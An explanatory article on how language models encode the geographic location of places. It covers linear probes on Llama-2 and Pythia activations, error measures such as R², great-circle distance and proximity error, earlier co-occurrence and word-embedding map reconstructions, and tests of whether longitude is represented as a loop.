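# Spatial and geographic representations in large language models

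## Places, coordinates and how a model's activations are read

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The models discussed here are trained without maps or images, but their training text constantly mentions places and sometimes gives their coordinates. The numbers that such a model computes while it processes a place name carry information about where the place is. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used a linear formula to recover the rough latitude and longitude of places around the world from these numbers. Researchers still disagree about what that result means. The study of spatial and geographic representations covers this internal information, the methods for reading it out, and the answers models give to questions about where things are.

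The methods need access to a model's internal numbers, so most of the work uses models whose weights anyone can download. Studies often use two model families, Llama-2 from Meta and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Both date from 2023 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

### A town's name inside a model

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, but many place names are split into several. Bloomington, for example, may become "Bloom" and "ington". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that 97% of the names in one collection took more than one Pythia token, with a median of three.

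The model then looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers. At this point "ington" has the same numbers whatever comes before it. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, the version of Llama-2 with 7 billion adjustable parameters, has 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list. A token's activation at a given layer is its list after that layer, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B. "Layer 0" means the list from the lookup table, before any layer has changed it. The model uses the activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

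In models of this type, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. "Bloom" could refer to a flower or begin a town's name, and the model can combine it with "ington" only when it reaches that second token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) makes the same point with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. "Space" could also begin "Space Station", so the model can link the name to Seattle only once it reaches "Needle". This may be why several earlier studies found facts about a multi-token name concentrated at its last token.

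Models join the pieces of a word in their early layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) measured how much attention goes to the five preceding positions and found the share highest in the early layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located the process more precisely with activation patching, copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. For English words in Llama-2-7B, attention in layer 1 carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the final one, and the MLP merges that signal with the final piece's own activations. Twelve models from eight families follow the same two steps, over one to five layers in some and five to ten in others, depending on how the model encodes token order.

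Gurnee and Tegmark therefore read the activation at the last token of each name. In "Dallas County, Iowa", that token belongs to the state, so its activation would mostly reflect "Iowa". To avoid this, they rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, instead averaged the activations of all the tokens in a short prompt. They added an administrative district to every city to distinguish London, Ontario from London in England, but this also gives the model the region in words.

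### Static embeddings and co-occurrence

Static embeddings, an older way of turning words into numbers, serve here as a baseline for comparison. They capture co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of how often each pair of words appears within a few words of each other in a large body of text. The counts for "Bloomington" would probably show "Indiana" and "campus" well above their usual level, and nearby towns would have somewhat similar counts. A static embedding compresses this kind of information into a short fixed vector for each word, so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. GloVe, a widely used set, has 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words and was built from 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text.

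A static word vector is the same whatever sentence the word appears in, so "Bloomington" has a single vector that pools all the towns of that name. For a name of several words, researchers usually average the words' vectors. The vector for the Space Needle is then halfway between those for "space" and "needle" and contains little information about Seattle. Entity vectors avoid this problem. The Wikipedia2Vec collection, for example, has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, fitted to predict the words around links to that article, so Bloomington, Indiana and Bloomington, Illinois have different vectors.

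Neither type of vector involves processing a name in context. If coordinates can be recovered from them, the information was already present in word associations, so a language model's activations show something more only if coordinates can be recovered from them more accurately. Barenholtz uses static embeddings as this kind of baseline. Comparison with entity vectors is not perfectly fair to a language model, because whoever looks up a vector has already decided which Bloomington is meant, while the model has to infer it from the name.

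### Probes and ridge regression

A probe is a simple model that predicts some property from activations. A linear probe does so with a weighted sum. Write a₁, a₂, … for the entries of a place's activation at one layer. The probe's estimate of latitude in Llama-2-7B is

latitude ≈ b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

and a second set of weights gives longitude. The weights are the same for every place. They can only work for both Bloomington and Nairobi if the activations vary with location in some consistent way.

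To find the weights, researchers start from a set of places with known coordinates. Let A be a table with one row per place and one column per activation entry, Y a table with the true latitude and longitude of each place, and W the weights. (The constant b drops out if one first subtracts the average from every column.) Ridge regression, the method Gurnee and Tegmark used, picks the weights

Ŵ = argmin over W of ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

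where "argmin" means the W that makes the expression after it smallest and I is the identity matrix. The term ‖Y − AW‖² adds up the squared differences between true and predicted coordinates. The term λ‖W‖² is a penalty on large weights. Without it, the regression can put huge weights of opposite sign on entries that nearly duplicate each other, and so fit accidents of the particular places in the set. A larger λ gives smaller weights and a more cautious fit. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate value by how well it predicts each training place from all the others.

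Researchers fit a probe on some of the places and report only how well it predicts the coordinates of the rest, because accuracy on the training places is little evidence that the activations encode location. The probe has 4,096 weights for each coordinate, so with 4,096 or fewer training places an unpenalised regression could in general reproduce every coordinate exactly, even if the activations were random numbers. New York City's list of points of interest includes many buildings that belong to the same complex, such as a university or an airport. Gurnee and Tegmark kept each complex on one side of the split so that near-copies of the training places would not inflate the score.

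A random split is still an easy test in one respect, because the probe has trained on hundreds of other places in the same country. A held-out block is harder because the researcher removes a whole country, state or continent from the training data and tests the probe only on places in that region.

When a probe accurately predicts the locations of places left out of its training, position can be decoded from the activations. This result does not show whether the model uses that information.

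### Measuring how far off a prediction is

The commonest score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for a probe that does worse than that on new places. No fixed R² counts as impressive. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained regressors only on the spelling of place names, represented as counts of two- to four-character sequences, without a language model. They reached an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for places in the United States. Spelling varies with language and language varies with region, so an ending like "-ington" hints at where a place is.

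R² also squares the errors, so a few very large ones can dominate the score. The median error in kilometres, the distance that half the predictions fall within, is much less sensitive to them. Representations with similar R² can have very different median errors. In Barenholtz's comparison, static entity vectors had an R² of 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, and the activations of a Pythia model had 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude, but the median error was 2,448 km for the entity vectors and 1,192 km for Pythia.

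Kilometres here means great-circle distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface of a sphere. The haversine formula computes it from two pairs of coordinates:

h = sin²(Δlat/2) + cos(lat₁) · cos(lat₂) · sin²(Δlon/2)

distance = 2r · arcsin(√h)

where Δlat and Δlon are the differences in latitude and longitude and r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km.

Two Russian towns on the Bering Sea coast show why errors in degrees are a poor substitute for distances. Anadyr lies at 64.7° north, 177.5° east, and Provideniya at 64.4° north, 173.3° west. Western longitudes are written as negative numbers, so if a probe places Provideniya exactly where Anadyr is, subtraction gives an error of 350.8 degrees of longitude. At the equator that would be about 39,000 km, almost the whole way around the world. The actual difference in longitude is only 9.2 degrees, because 180° east and 180° west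 are the same line and the towns lie on either side of it.

Even a difference of 9.2 degrees in longitude exaggerates the error, because lines of longitude converge towards the poles, while a degree of latitude stays nearly the same length everywhere. The US Geological Survey's *How much distance does a degree, minute, and second cover* gives the length of a degree at 38° north as about 69 miles (111 km) for latitude and 54.6 miles (88 km) for longitude. At the equator, 9.2 degrees of longitude would be about 1,030 km, but the haversine formula gives h ≈ 0.0012 and a distance of about 440 km between Anadyr and Provideniya. The formula needs no special rule for the 180° meridian, since sin²(Δlon/2) has the same value for 350.8 degrees as for 9.2.

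Ordinary ridge regression has no such protection. It minimises squared error in degrees, so it counts the 350.8-degree miss more than 1,400 times as heavily as a 9.2-degree one. Few inhabited places lie near the 180° meridian, so the effect on a worldwide average is probably small, but the distortion at high latitudes is more widespread. Chen and colleagues dealt with both problems by training probes to minimise great-circle distance directly. The one-step solution above doesn't work for this measure, so the weights have to be found by gradual adjustment.

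The same error in kilometres matters more in some regions than in others. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that an error of 500 km is serious on the East Coast of the United States but much less serious in Siberia. To account for this, they use proximity error, which for each place is the fraction of places in the dataset whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. If the dataset has 10,000 places and 700 of the predictions are closer to the real Bloomington than Bloomington's own prediction, its proximity error is 0.07. Zero is the best possible score and 0.5 is chance. The measure depends on which places are in the dataset. Gurnee and Tegmark drew theirs from English Wikipedia, which covers English-speaking countries most densely, so a miss of a given size tends to produce a higher proximity error there.

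### Three questions about the evidence

Researchers disagree about whether the terms "map" and "world model" apply. Gurnee and Tegmark say they extracted a literal map and found basic ingredients of a world model, whereas Barenholtz argues that word associations could produce much the same decoding accuracy. Chen and colleagues hold that a world model should also guide what a system does, which no probe score can establish.

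The disagreement is over three questions, each of which needs its own evidence. One is whether position can be decoded at all. A probe can show this if it is tested on unseen places and scores higher than predictions from the spelling or static embeddings of the same names.

Another question is whether the decoded positions form a map or only sort places into regions. Suppose a model's activations contained a separate marker for each country and nothing else about location. A linear probe could learn to map each marker to that country's average latitude and longitude. Bloomington and Seattle would both land near the middle of the United States, and the world plot would look convincing, but the geometry would have come from the coordinates used to train the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection to their own work. To test it, researchers can compare the probe with a country-mean predictor,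 which is given each place's true country and predicts that country's average coordinates. They can also compute the within-country correlation, which subtracts country averages and checks whether the probe still puts places in the right order inside a country. Held-out blocks also help test the objection, since a probe cannot have learned the average position of a country missing from its training data.

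Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, treat this question as open and study it through the text models write. They trained models on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, then had them describe locations in parts of each city that the training data did not cover. A model may be recalling its training data when it writes "a short walk from the beach" for a listing it was trained on, but an apt description of a neighbourhood with no training listings requires some relation between nearby locations. Models that received coordinates as text did best at recall, while models that received a continuous numerical encoding of location did better in the uncovered areas. The experiment tests what models can learn from further training with a purpose-built input, so it does not settle how an ordinary model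 organises the places in its original training text.

Researchers add a probe from outside the model, and it can find positions that play no part in the model's output. To test whether the model uses these positions, researchers need to intervene by changing the activations while the model runs. For example, they could shift Bloomington's activation in the direction that the probe associates with Europe and see whether the model names a different country when it continues "Bloomington is a town in". They would also need to try a random shift of the same size as a control, because any large enough disturbance may alter the output. A positive result would not settle whether the model has a map, because a model with only country markers could change its answer in the same way.

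## Geography recovered from word co-occurrence before large language models

Psychologists recovered rough maps from text more than a decade before anyone probed Llama-2. They wanted to know how much of a person's geographical knowledge could come from reading rather than from maps and travel, so they first had to measure how much geography ordinary text contains. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, expected writers to mention neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones. For example, Memphis should be mentioned with Nashville more often than with Chicago, even in articles about other subjects.

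### Fifty American cities in three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan studied 50 of the largest cities in the United States using samples of three to five million words each from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, published from 1994 to 1996. In samples this small, Memphis and Nashville may never appear in the same paragraph. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), a forerunner of today's static embeddings, reduces this problem by comparing the other words that appear around each name.

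LSA starts from a table with one row for each word and one column for each paragraph, where each cell holds a weighted count of how often the word appears in that paragraph. The table for the New York Times had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. Singular value decomposition then compresses each row to a vector of 300 numbers, keeping the strongest patterns in the table. Two cities that both appear alongside "Tennessee" can end up with similar vectors even if they never appear in the same paragraph. The similarity of two cities is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

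Fifty cities make 1,225 pairs, each with its own similarity. Multidimensional scaling turns these into a layout on a flat surface. It first needs distances, which should be small for similar pairs. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, convert a similarity s into a distance with

d = e^(−γs)

where γ is a positive constant. A program then places one point per city and moves the points step by step until the gaps between them match these distances as closely as possible. A common measure of the mismatch is

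stress = √[ Σ (dᵢⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)² / Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ]

where xᵢ is the position of city i in the layout and both sums run over all pairs. With 1,225 distances to match and only 100 numbers to adjust, two for each city, the result is a compromise. Louwerse and Zwaan's layouts accounted for 51% to 62% of the variance in the distances. Some of the rest presumably reflects things that have little to do with location, such as a shared industry.

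Up to this point the procedure uses no latitudes or longitudes. It also leaves the orientation open, because rotating the layout or flipping it over does not change any of the distances between points. The true coordinates come in only at the last step, called bidimensional regression, which finds the best alignment of the layout with the real map. One common version fits

longitude ≈ a₁ + b₁x + c₁y

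latitude ≈ a₂ + b₂x + c₂y

where x and y are a city's position in the layout. The score is a correlation, r, between the aligned positions and the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. With only six adjustable numbers for the whole map, far fewer than a probe has, this alignment can add very little geometry of its own. A good match is therefore stronger evidence than the same score from a probe that the arrangement was already in the text.

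The matches were modest, with correlations of 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal (28% of the variance in position), 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times (18%) and 0.28 for the New York Times (8%). The Wall Street Journal layout captured east–west position (r = 0.61) better than north–south (0.32), while the New York Times layout captured north–south position better. Each layout was comparatively inaccurate for its newspaper's own part of the country. Errors for western cities, for example, were largest in the Los Angeles Times layout.

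Ambiguous names probably lowered the scores. LSA handled single words, so the "New" in "New York" was the same word as the "new" in "new house", and the similarity between New York and New Orleans was 0.88. Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, so shared state names could have raised the scores by making cities look similar. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on Google's Web 1T collection, which lists short word sequences from a trillion words of web text. Without LSA, they counted how often two city names fell within four or five words of each other. The correlation was 0.32, so the result did not depend on newspapers or on LSA, but the simpler method needed about 250,000 times as much text.

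Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, later got correlations above 0.6 from all three newspapers by changing the settings, for example leaving out short documents or keeping 200 numbers per word instead of 300. They chose those settings by comparing the layouts with the true map of the same 50 cities, so the gain might have been smaller for other cities.

### Middle-earth, China and the Middle East

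Tolkien's fiction offers an unusual test because readers can know Middle-earth only from the books and their maps. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the method to *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* and found that co-occurrences of city names predicted the cities' longitude and latitude on the map of Middle-earth. They also asked two groups to draw the cities' positions: people who had read the books, and people who had memorised the map but never seen the text. Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse (2013), in *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics*, report that the map group's drawings were closer to the true layout, while the readers' drawings were closer to the layout computed from co-occurrences. This fits the idea that readers absorb some geography from word patterns. However,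 these novels may be an easy case, because they follow travellers from one place to the next, which puts neighbouring places close together in the text.

Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, used more mixed material. From 86 megabytes of Chinese books on history, philosophy, economics and other subjects, they recovered the layout of 48 Chinese cities with a correlation of 0.57. For 50 Middle Eastern cities in Arabic books and news, the correlation was 0.53. When they paired layouts and cities at random 1,000 times, the average correlation was 0.13, so the New York Times result of 0.28 for American cities was only a little above chance.

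None of these layouts can distinguish a map from its mirror image. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, obtained direction from the words for it. They took static vectors for 25 European capitals in eight languages and defined a "linguistic latitude":

linguistic latitude = cos(city, "North") − cos(city, "South")

They used "East" and "West" in the same way for longitude. Northern capitals tended to have vectors closer to "North", and measuring this required no fitting to a map. But the relationship was weak, with true latitude accounting for 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude and true longitude for only 10% of the variance in linguistic longitude.

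### What a text needs to contain

These studies show that layouts can be recovered from text, but several features of real text could explain why. Writers name nearby cities together, describe them in similar words, and sometimes state outright that one lies north of another. Avery and colleagues separated two of these features by writing artificial texts about invented maps. Each map had 20 cities, named A to T, and each text consisted of 10,000 short statements such as "A north_of B". Every pair of cities appeared equally often in one version, while nearby pairs appeared more often than distant ones in the other.

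They applied LSA and three later methods, including GloVe, to the texts. When nearby pairs of cities appeared more often, 23 of the 24 combinations of method, map and type of statement produced correlations between 0.67 and 1.00. When all pairs appeared equally often, 22 of the 24 correlations were below 0.5, even though half of these texts gave the compass direction between every two cities. The two exceptions reached 0.77 on a map made of two clusters, where placing each city in the right cluster is enough to produce a fair match.

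The standard methods recovered maps mainly from how often names occur together and used little of what the sentences stated. Avery and colleagues also tried a method that stores every statement separately and compares two cities by how each relates to the same third city. This method could reconstruct the maps from the evenly sampled texts, so the statements did contain the necessary information. A language model also processes whole sentences, so it could in principle learn from stated directions as well as from co-occurrence.

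### Predicting coordinates from word vectors

Multidimensional scaling asks whether a map emerges without coordinates. Researchers who supply the coordinates of some places and predict those of others get more accurate positions. Recchia and Louwerse tried this with 1,283 American places of known location. To place one of the original 50 cities, they ranked the known places by pointwise mutual information,

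I(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

which compares how often two names occur together with how often they would if they were independent. They then averaged the coordinates of the top-ranked places, leaving out any more than 600 miles from the centre of the group. The correlation with the true positions was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many places they averaged. Part of the improvement came from the text, because this experiment used the trillion-word web collection, and the earlier ones had used newspapers.

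Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, came closer to present-day probing. They used Word2Vec embeddings, static word vectors that a small neural network learned by predicting the words around each word in 100 billion words of news. For 260 countries and 1,645 cities, they trained logistic regressions on these vectors to predict hundreds of facts in the Freebase database, including latitude and longitude, and tested them on places left out of training. They scored each numeric prediction by how far it moved a place from its true rank in the full list. Countries' latitude and longitude had the best score of any group of numeric facts, at 0.07, or about 18 ranks in a list of 250. Always guessing the mean scored 0.30.

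Gupta and colleagues used regression on word vectors to predict facts about countries that varied with region and development. They predicted telephone calling codes well (0.12), because codes beginning with 2 are mostly African and those beginning with 3 or 4 are European. They predicted numeric ISO codes, which follow roughly alphabetical order, no better than by guessing the mean. They also predicted a country's continent from the vectors correctly 98% of the time, which may explain much of the success with latitude and longitude.

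Researchers usually judged word embeddings by how well they matched people's ratings of word similarity. In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017), Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues proposed evaluating embeddings by geography instead, as a more objective test. Their method finds the linear transformation that best fits a set of embeddings to the real positions of cities, then measures how far each city still lies from its true position.

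### BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 against Word2Vec

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) ran the same kind of test on language models in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* They used GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The test covered 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each name into short sentences such as "She moved to X" and averaged the activations of the name's tokens over the last four layers.

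Their main task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on 80% of the places and tested them on the rest. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the places ten times and retrained the probes. They also predicted population and whether two countries share a border. The table gives the mean error for cities in kilometres and the accuracy of the border predictions.

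| Model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 km | 2,612 km | 85% |
| BERT, base | 3,780 km | 4,195 km | 86% |
| BERT, large | 3,077 km | 3,315 km | 87% |
| RoBERTa, base | 4,148 km | 4,278 km | 82% |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 km | 3,876 km | 84% |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 km | 4,613 km | 81% |
| Shuffled control | about 6,900 km | about 8,000 km | about 50% |

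Every model did far better than its control, so all of them contained some information about position. Only the large BERT beat Word2Vec on cities, and only with the linear probe. Its average error was 3,077 km, nearly three times the distance from Paris to Rome. Liétard and colleagues describe the predictions as relatively accurate by continent but not precise. This weakness was not apparent in the border task, where even the worst model got four in five pairs right.

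Liétard and colleagues also compared cosines between cities, as the earlier psychologists had done. In Word2Vec, two cities in the same country had an average similarity of 0.51, against 0.24 for cities in different countries. In GPT-2, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. Nearly all of GPT-2's city activations pointed in the same direction, so multidimensional scaling would have had little variation to use, and any information about location lay in small differences that took a trained probe to detect.

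The comparison does not isolate the effect of processing a name in context, because the Word2Vec vectors were trained on at least 100 billion words of news and BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Within each model family, the larger model located cities better, which Liétard and colleagues took as a sign that text contained more geographic information than the smaller models had extracted.

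Barenholtz writes that Gurnee and Tegmark criticised this study for using small models and only a few hundred cities. The study in fact used 3,527 cities, but its models were small. The large BERT has fewer layers than Llama-2-7B, and its activations, with 1,024 numbers each, are a quarter as long. Barenholtz also tested static embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's collection of 39,585 places, which they had not done themselves, and obtained an R² of 0.50 to 0.59.

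## Linear probes for latitude and longitude in large language models

Barenholtz tested static embeddings on 39,585 places from a dataset that Gurnee and Tegmark built in 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark wanted to know how accurately a linear probe could locate places from the activations of models far larger than BERT or GPT-2, and whether it could also do so within a single country and a single city. Their study appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024, and later researchers have reused its data to check its conclusions.

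### Three collections of places

For the world collection, Gurnee and Tegmark took names and coordinates from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They included populated places, natural places such as lakes, and structures such as buildings and bridges. They dropped places whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020, because a model would probably not know them. The remaining names include Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica. The mix of types varies by country. For example, the collection has many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country.

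About a quarter of the names originally ended in a state or province. Rewriting them, for example as "Iowa's Dallas County", keeps "Iowa" in the text, and attention can carry it to the last token. For these names, a probe could get the region right even if the model stored no information about the county.

The United States collection has 29,997 places in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. It starts with the American structures and natural places in the world collection and adds colleges, counties, cities and ZIP codes. It includes only cities with at least 500 inhabitants. Some places share a name, such as the 31 counties called Washington, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept a shared name only if one place had at least twice the population of the next largest.

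The New York City collection has 19,838 places from the city government's list of points of interest, including schools, churches, stations, bridges and public housing. Gurnee and Tegmark removed many buoys from the list. Most of the remaining places have probably been written about much less than those in the other two collections.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through three sizes of Llama-2 and six sizes of Pythia, saved the last token's activation at each layer, and fitted a ridge regression to each layer's activations. Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so they compared the Llama-2 models at 60% of their depth.

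They also trained a small neural network on the same activations. If a is an activation, the network computes

h = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

coordinates ≈ W₂h + b₂

where h has 256 entries and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This network can fit curved relationships that a weighted sum cannot. For Llama-2-70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries, it has about two million weights, while the linear probe has about 16,000. The table gives R² on places left out of training.

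| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-7B | Neural network | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | Linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-13B | Neural network | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| Llama-2-70B | Neural network | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

The neural network never scored more than 0.02 higher than the linear probe, and it did worse in New York City with all three models. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent location linearly, or at least that a linear formula can read it out. The second claim is safer, because a network with two million weights can overfit a few tens of thousands of places and so might have missed some nonlinear structure. Nearly all the places also lie far from the 180° meridian,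 where a linear probe would score about the same whether the model's map was flat or gently curved.

Garg checked how much of these scores the spelling of the names could explain. The measure was the share of the remaining variance that the activations account for:

share = (R² of probe − R² from spelling) / (1 − R² from spelling)

With spelling scores of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States, the shares are 70% and 63% for Llama-2-7B and 77% and 75% for Llama-2-70B. These figures are approximate, because a better model of spelling would lower them and the formula understates them by assuming that a perfect score is possible. Even so, most of what spelling leaves unexplained at these two scales can be decoded from Llama-2's activations.

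### One probe for cities, lakes and buildings

A linear probe could score well even if a model stored the latitude of cities along one direction in its activations and the latitude of lakes along an unrelated direction, because the probe could learn both and add them. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of place out of the probe's training data and measured its accuracy on that type. The table shows the average proximity error (0.5 is chance) with and without that type in the training data.

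| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.120 → 0.151 | 0.206 → 0.262 | 0.313 → 0.367 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.117 → 0.147 | 0.197 → 0.259 | 0.310 → 0.377 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.113 → 0.147 | 0.173 → 0.203 | 0.266 → 0.322 |

Accuracy fell on the held-out types, but in the world and United States collections it stayed well above chance, so the directions for different types must be largely the same. Gurnee and Tegmark held out only types that made up less than half of the training data, so populated places always stayed in the world training set. The test shows that a probe trained largely on towns and cities also works for lakes and buildings, but nobody has tested the reverse.

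The result also doesn't rule out separate country markers, since a Canadian lake and a Canadian city could share one. Gurnee and Tegmark addressed this objection by holding out whole countries, which raised the error but left it well below chance.

### Principal components

The probes have thousands of weights, so they could memorise the training places. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore tried probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the activations vary most, without using latitude or longitude. They then kept only the top k directions, called principal components, and fitted a linear probe to each place's position along them.

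They scored these probes with R² and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order. The two scores can differ widely. Suppose four towns lie at latitudes 0, 10, 20 and 60, and a probe predicts 20, 21, 22 and 23. The order is perfect, so the rank correlation is 1, but R² is only about 0.09 because the predictions are bunched together.

As the probe used more principal components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². Gurnee and Tegmark inferred that location accounts for enough of the variation to appear among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs its remaining weights to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. The first several components mostly separated types of place, which they believed was why a probe needs more than two or three.

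Part of this gap arises because, for a well-fitted linear prediction, R² is roughly the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.7 therefore corresponds to an R² of about 0.5, whatever coordinate system the model uses. The appearance of location among the early components is better evidence, because PCA picked them without being given any coordinates. However, this is evidence that geography accounts for much of the variation in the activations, which broad regional groupings could produce as well as a map could.

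### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark ended with a conjecture about the form the model's own coordinate system might take. They suggested a hierarchical mesh, in which the model has a set of reference points at each of several scales and represents a place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. At a single scale, this would mean

a ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

where a is the location-related part of a place's activation, each v is the direction for one reference point and each c is a weight. A linear probe can read such a code. If it learns to turn each direction v into the coordinates y of that reference point, then it turns the whole activation into c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + …, the same weighted combination of real coordinates.

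For instance, if two of the reference points were at Indianapolis (39.8° north, 86.2° west) and Louisville (38.3° north, 85.8° west), and the model represented Bloomington, Indiana with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on them, the probe would output about 39.2° north, 86.0° west, roughly 45 km east of the town.

The separate country markers described earlier are the crudest mesh, with one reference point per country and all the weight on that point. The conjecture therefore covers any level of detail from sorting places into countries to locating them precisely. Gurnee and Tegmark expected larger models to have more reference points, finer scales such as neighbourhoods within cities, and more accurate weights. They did not test any of this, but proposed looking for the reference points with sparse autoencoders, networks that try to break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of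 which are active at once.

### Positions within a city

The probes performed worst on New York City, where Llama-2-70B also had its largest relative lead over the smaller models. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg's comparison weakens this interpretation, because spelling alone gives an R² of 0.33 for New York, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Llama-2-7B scores below that interval and Llama-2-70B scores within it. The names often contain boroughs or numbers that indicate the location, and a larger model may make better use of them. Garg also reran the probe for Llama-2-7B and got 0.218, compared with the published 0.219, so the low score is reproducible.

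Chu and colleagues found little order at this scale in three newer models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Before any training on the Airbnb listings, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B wrote descriptions of positions in Los Angeles and London that were less similar to the real ones than descriptions picked at random from the listings. When Chu and colleagues grouped the models' activations by similarity and coloured a map of Los Angeles by group, the colours were scattered almost at random.

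After that training, a small neural network could predict latitude and longitude more accurately from the activations of all three models. Models that received location as a continuous numerical encoding often did at least as well as models that saw the coordinates as text, and their groups formed more compact areas on the map. This test used positions as inputs, while the New York test used place names, but both suggest that ordinary training gives models at most a rough layout of a city.

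A much smaller model can learn such a layout from suitable data. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained from scratch on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave the starting point, the destination and a sequence of turns such as north or south-west. From the model's activations, Beckmann and colleagues decoded 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on held-out data. Linear probes also identified the next intersection after a given turn in 89.2% of cases at intersections left out of the probes' training. Intersections close together on the map tended to have similar directions in the activations, although the model grouped them more strongly by which turns are legal there. Since a network of this general kind can represent a city's street grid, Llama-2's poor results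 in New York probably reflect how little its training text revealed about the places.

### Longitude as a line or a loop

The probes so far treat longitude as a straight scale from −180 to 180, although its two ends meet in the Pacific. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models represent these ends as joined. They used text embedding models, which turn a whole piece of text into a single vector. Companies often offer these models only as an online service, without access to internal activations.

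Their method needs no regression. They choose a few "seed pairs" of places from opposite extremes, take the vectors p and q for each pair, and add up the differences to get an axis:

d = Σ (p − q)

A place with vector c then gets the score cos(c, d), which is high if c resembles the places at one end more than those at the other. Gatti and colleagues computed a similar "linguistic latitude" for European capitals, but used the words "North" and "South" instead of actual places. Two seed pairs were enough for well-known sites around the world, including the Svalbard seed vault and the Golden Gate Bridge, which were added as extremes. The scores from Google's text-embedding-004 correlated at 0.80 with true latitude and 0.94 with true longitude. They put Stonehenge and Machu Picchu near their real positions, but the Statue of Liberty was far off, perhaps because it has many replicas or because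 "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

To test for a loop, Feuerstein and colleagues took the most-viewed populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's world collection and split them into three arcs: Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo to Manhattan across the Pacific. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well the scores ordered the places in each arc. τ was 0.79 for the first arc, 0.45 for the second and 0.85 for the third.

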